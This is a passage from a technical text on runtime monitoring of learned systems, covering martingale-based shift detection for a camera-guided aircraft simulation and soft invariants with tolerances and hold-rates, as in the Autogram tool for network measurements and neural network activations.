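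The cause of a change may also determine whether the bounds should change. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, studied a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. A degraded camera changes the images but should not change the distribution of estimated positions, whereas a new airport changes both. They therefore monitored inputs and outputs separately. They recommend replacing the sensor if the camera is degraded, and collecting data and retraining if the airport is new.

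Each monitor trains a small network to tell recent samples from old ones. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by about 1.46 after a correct guess and by about 0.54 after a wrong one, and gives an alert when it reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the network can't guess better than chance, and the probability of the score ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. The monitors detected the degraded camera after 14.9 samples on average and the new airport after 21.7, compared with 38.1 and 62.8 for an earlier method. The camera result is close to the fastest possible, since reaching 100 takes 13 samples even if every guess is correct.

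Inferred invariants can also help detect changes over a stream of inputs. If a box is expected to reject 0.13% of independent inputs, the chance of it rejecting five or more out of 100 is less than one in a million. Five rejections would therefore be strong evidence of a change, although each rejected prediction may still be right.

### Accepting exceptions

The remaining option is to stop requiring that an invariant hold exactly on every recorded run. *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (Hè, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) does this for computer networks. For example, the traffic leaving a router should equal the sum of the traffic on its outgoing links. In real measurements the two differ by a few percent, partly because some counters include header bytes that others leave out. Daikon would discard the equality after the first such measurement.

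A soft invariant is a relation with a tolerance, which is how far the two sides may differ, and a hold-rate, which is the share of observations within that tolerance. The tool Autogram prompts a language model with the variables' names and descriptions to suggest which forms of relation are worth testing. An ordinary program then tests every relation of those forms. It sets each tolerance from the relation's own errors and keeps the relation only if a conservative estimate of its hold-rate is high enough. Tolerances have a fixed maximum because any false relation would pass with a wide enough one.

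On data from two public networks, Autogram recovered all the invariants that experts had identified. A tool that accepts only exact rules recovered 19.8% of them on one network and 15.1% on the other. These results are preliminary, but they are good evidence that exact rules miss most of the useful relations in noisy measurements.

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect because a router's counters are noisy measurements of quantities that balance, whereas a recorded activation is the exact value the network used, apart from rounding. If a linear relation between neurons is off by 3%, there is usually no exact law behind it, and the difference may affect the output. As with Oca, the lack of meaningful names is another obstacle, although the layer, token position and component type could help limit the search.

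Nearly all learned linear relations are only approximate, and soft invariants suit these better than exact ones do. If a monitor checks 1,000 independent soft invariants that each hold on 99% of normal inputs, a normal input breaks about ten on average, and almost every input breaks at least one. The monitor should therefore count the failures and warn only when they exceed a threshold, such as 25, instead of warning whenever one invariant fails. Real neurons are correlated, so the user would have to choose the threshold from separate runs on normal inputs.

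A hold-rate, like a range, comes from the recorded runs, so it may no longer apply when the source changes. Its advantage is that the user can keep measuring it. If a relation's hold-rate falls from 99% to 90% after an update or a change of season, something has changed, and the user can investigate before deciding whether to widen the tolerance, record new runs or repair the system.
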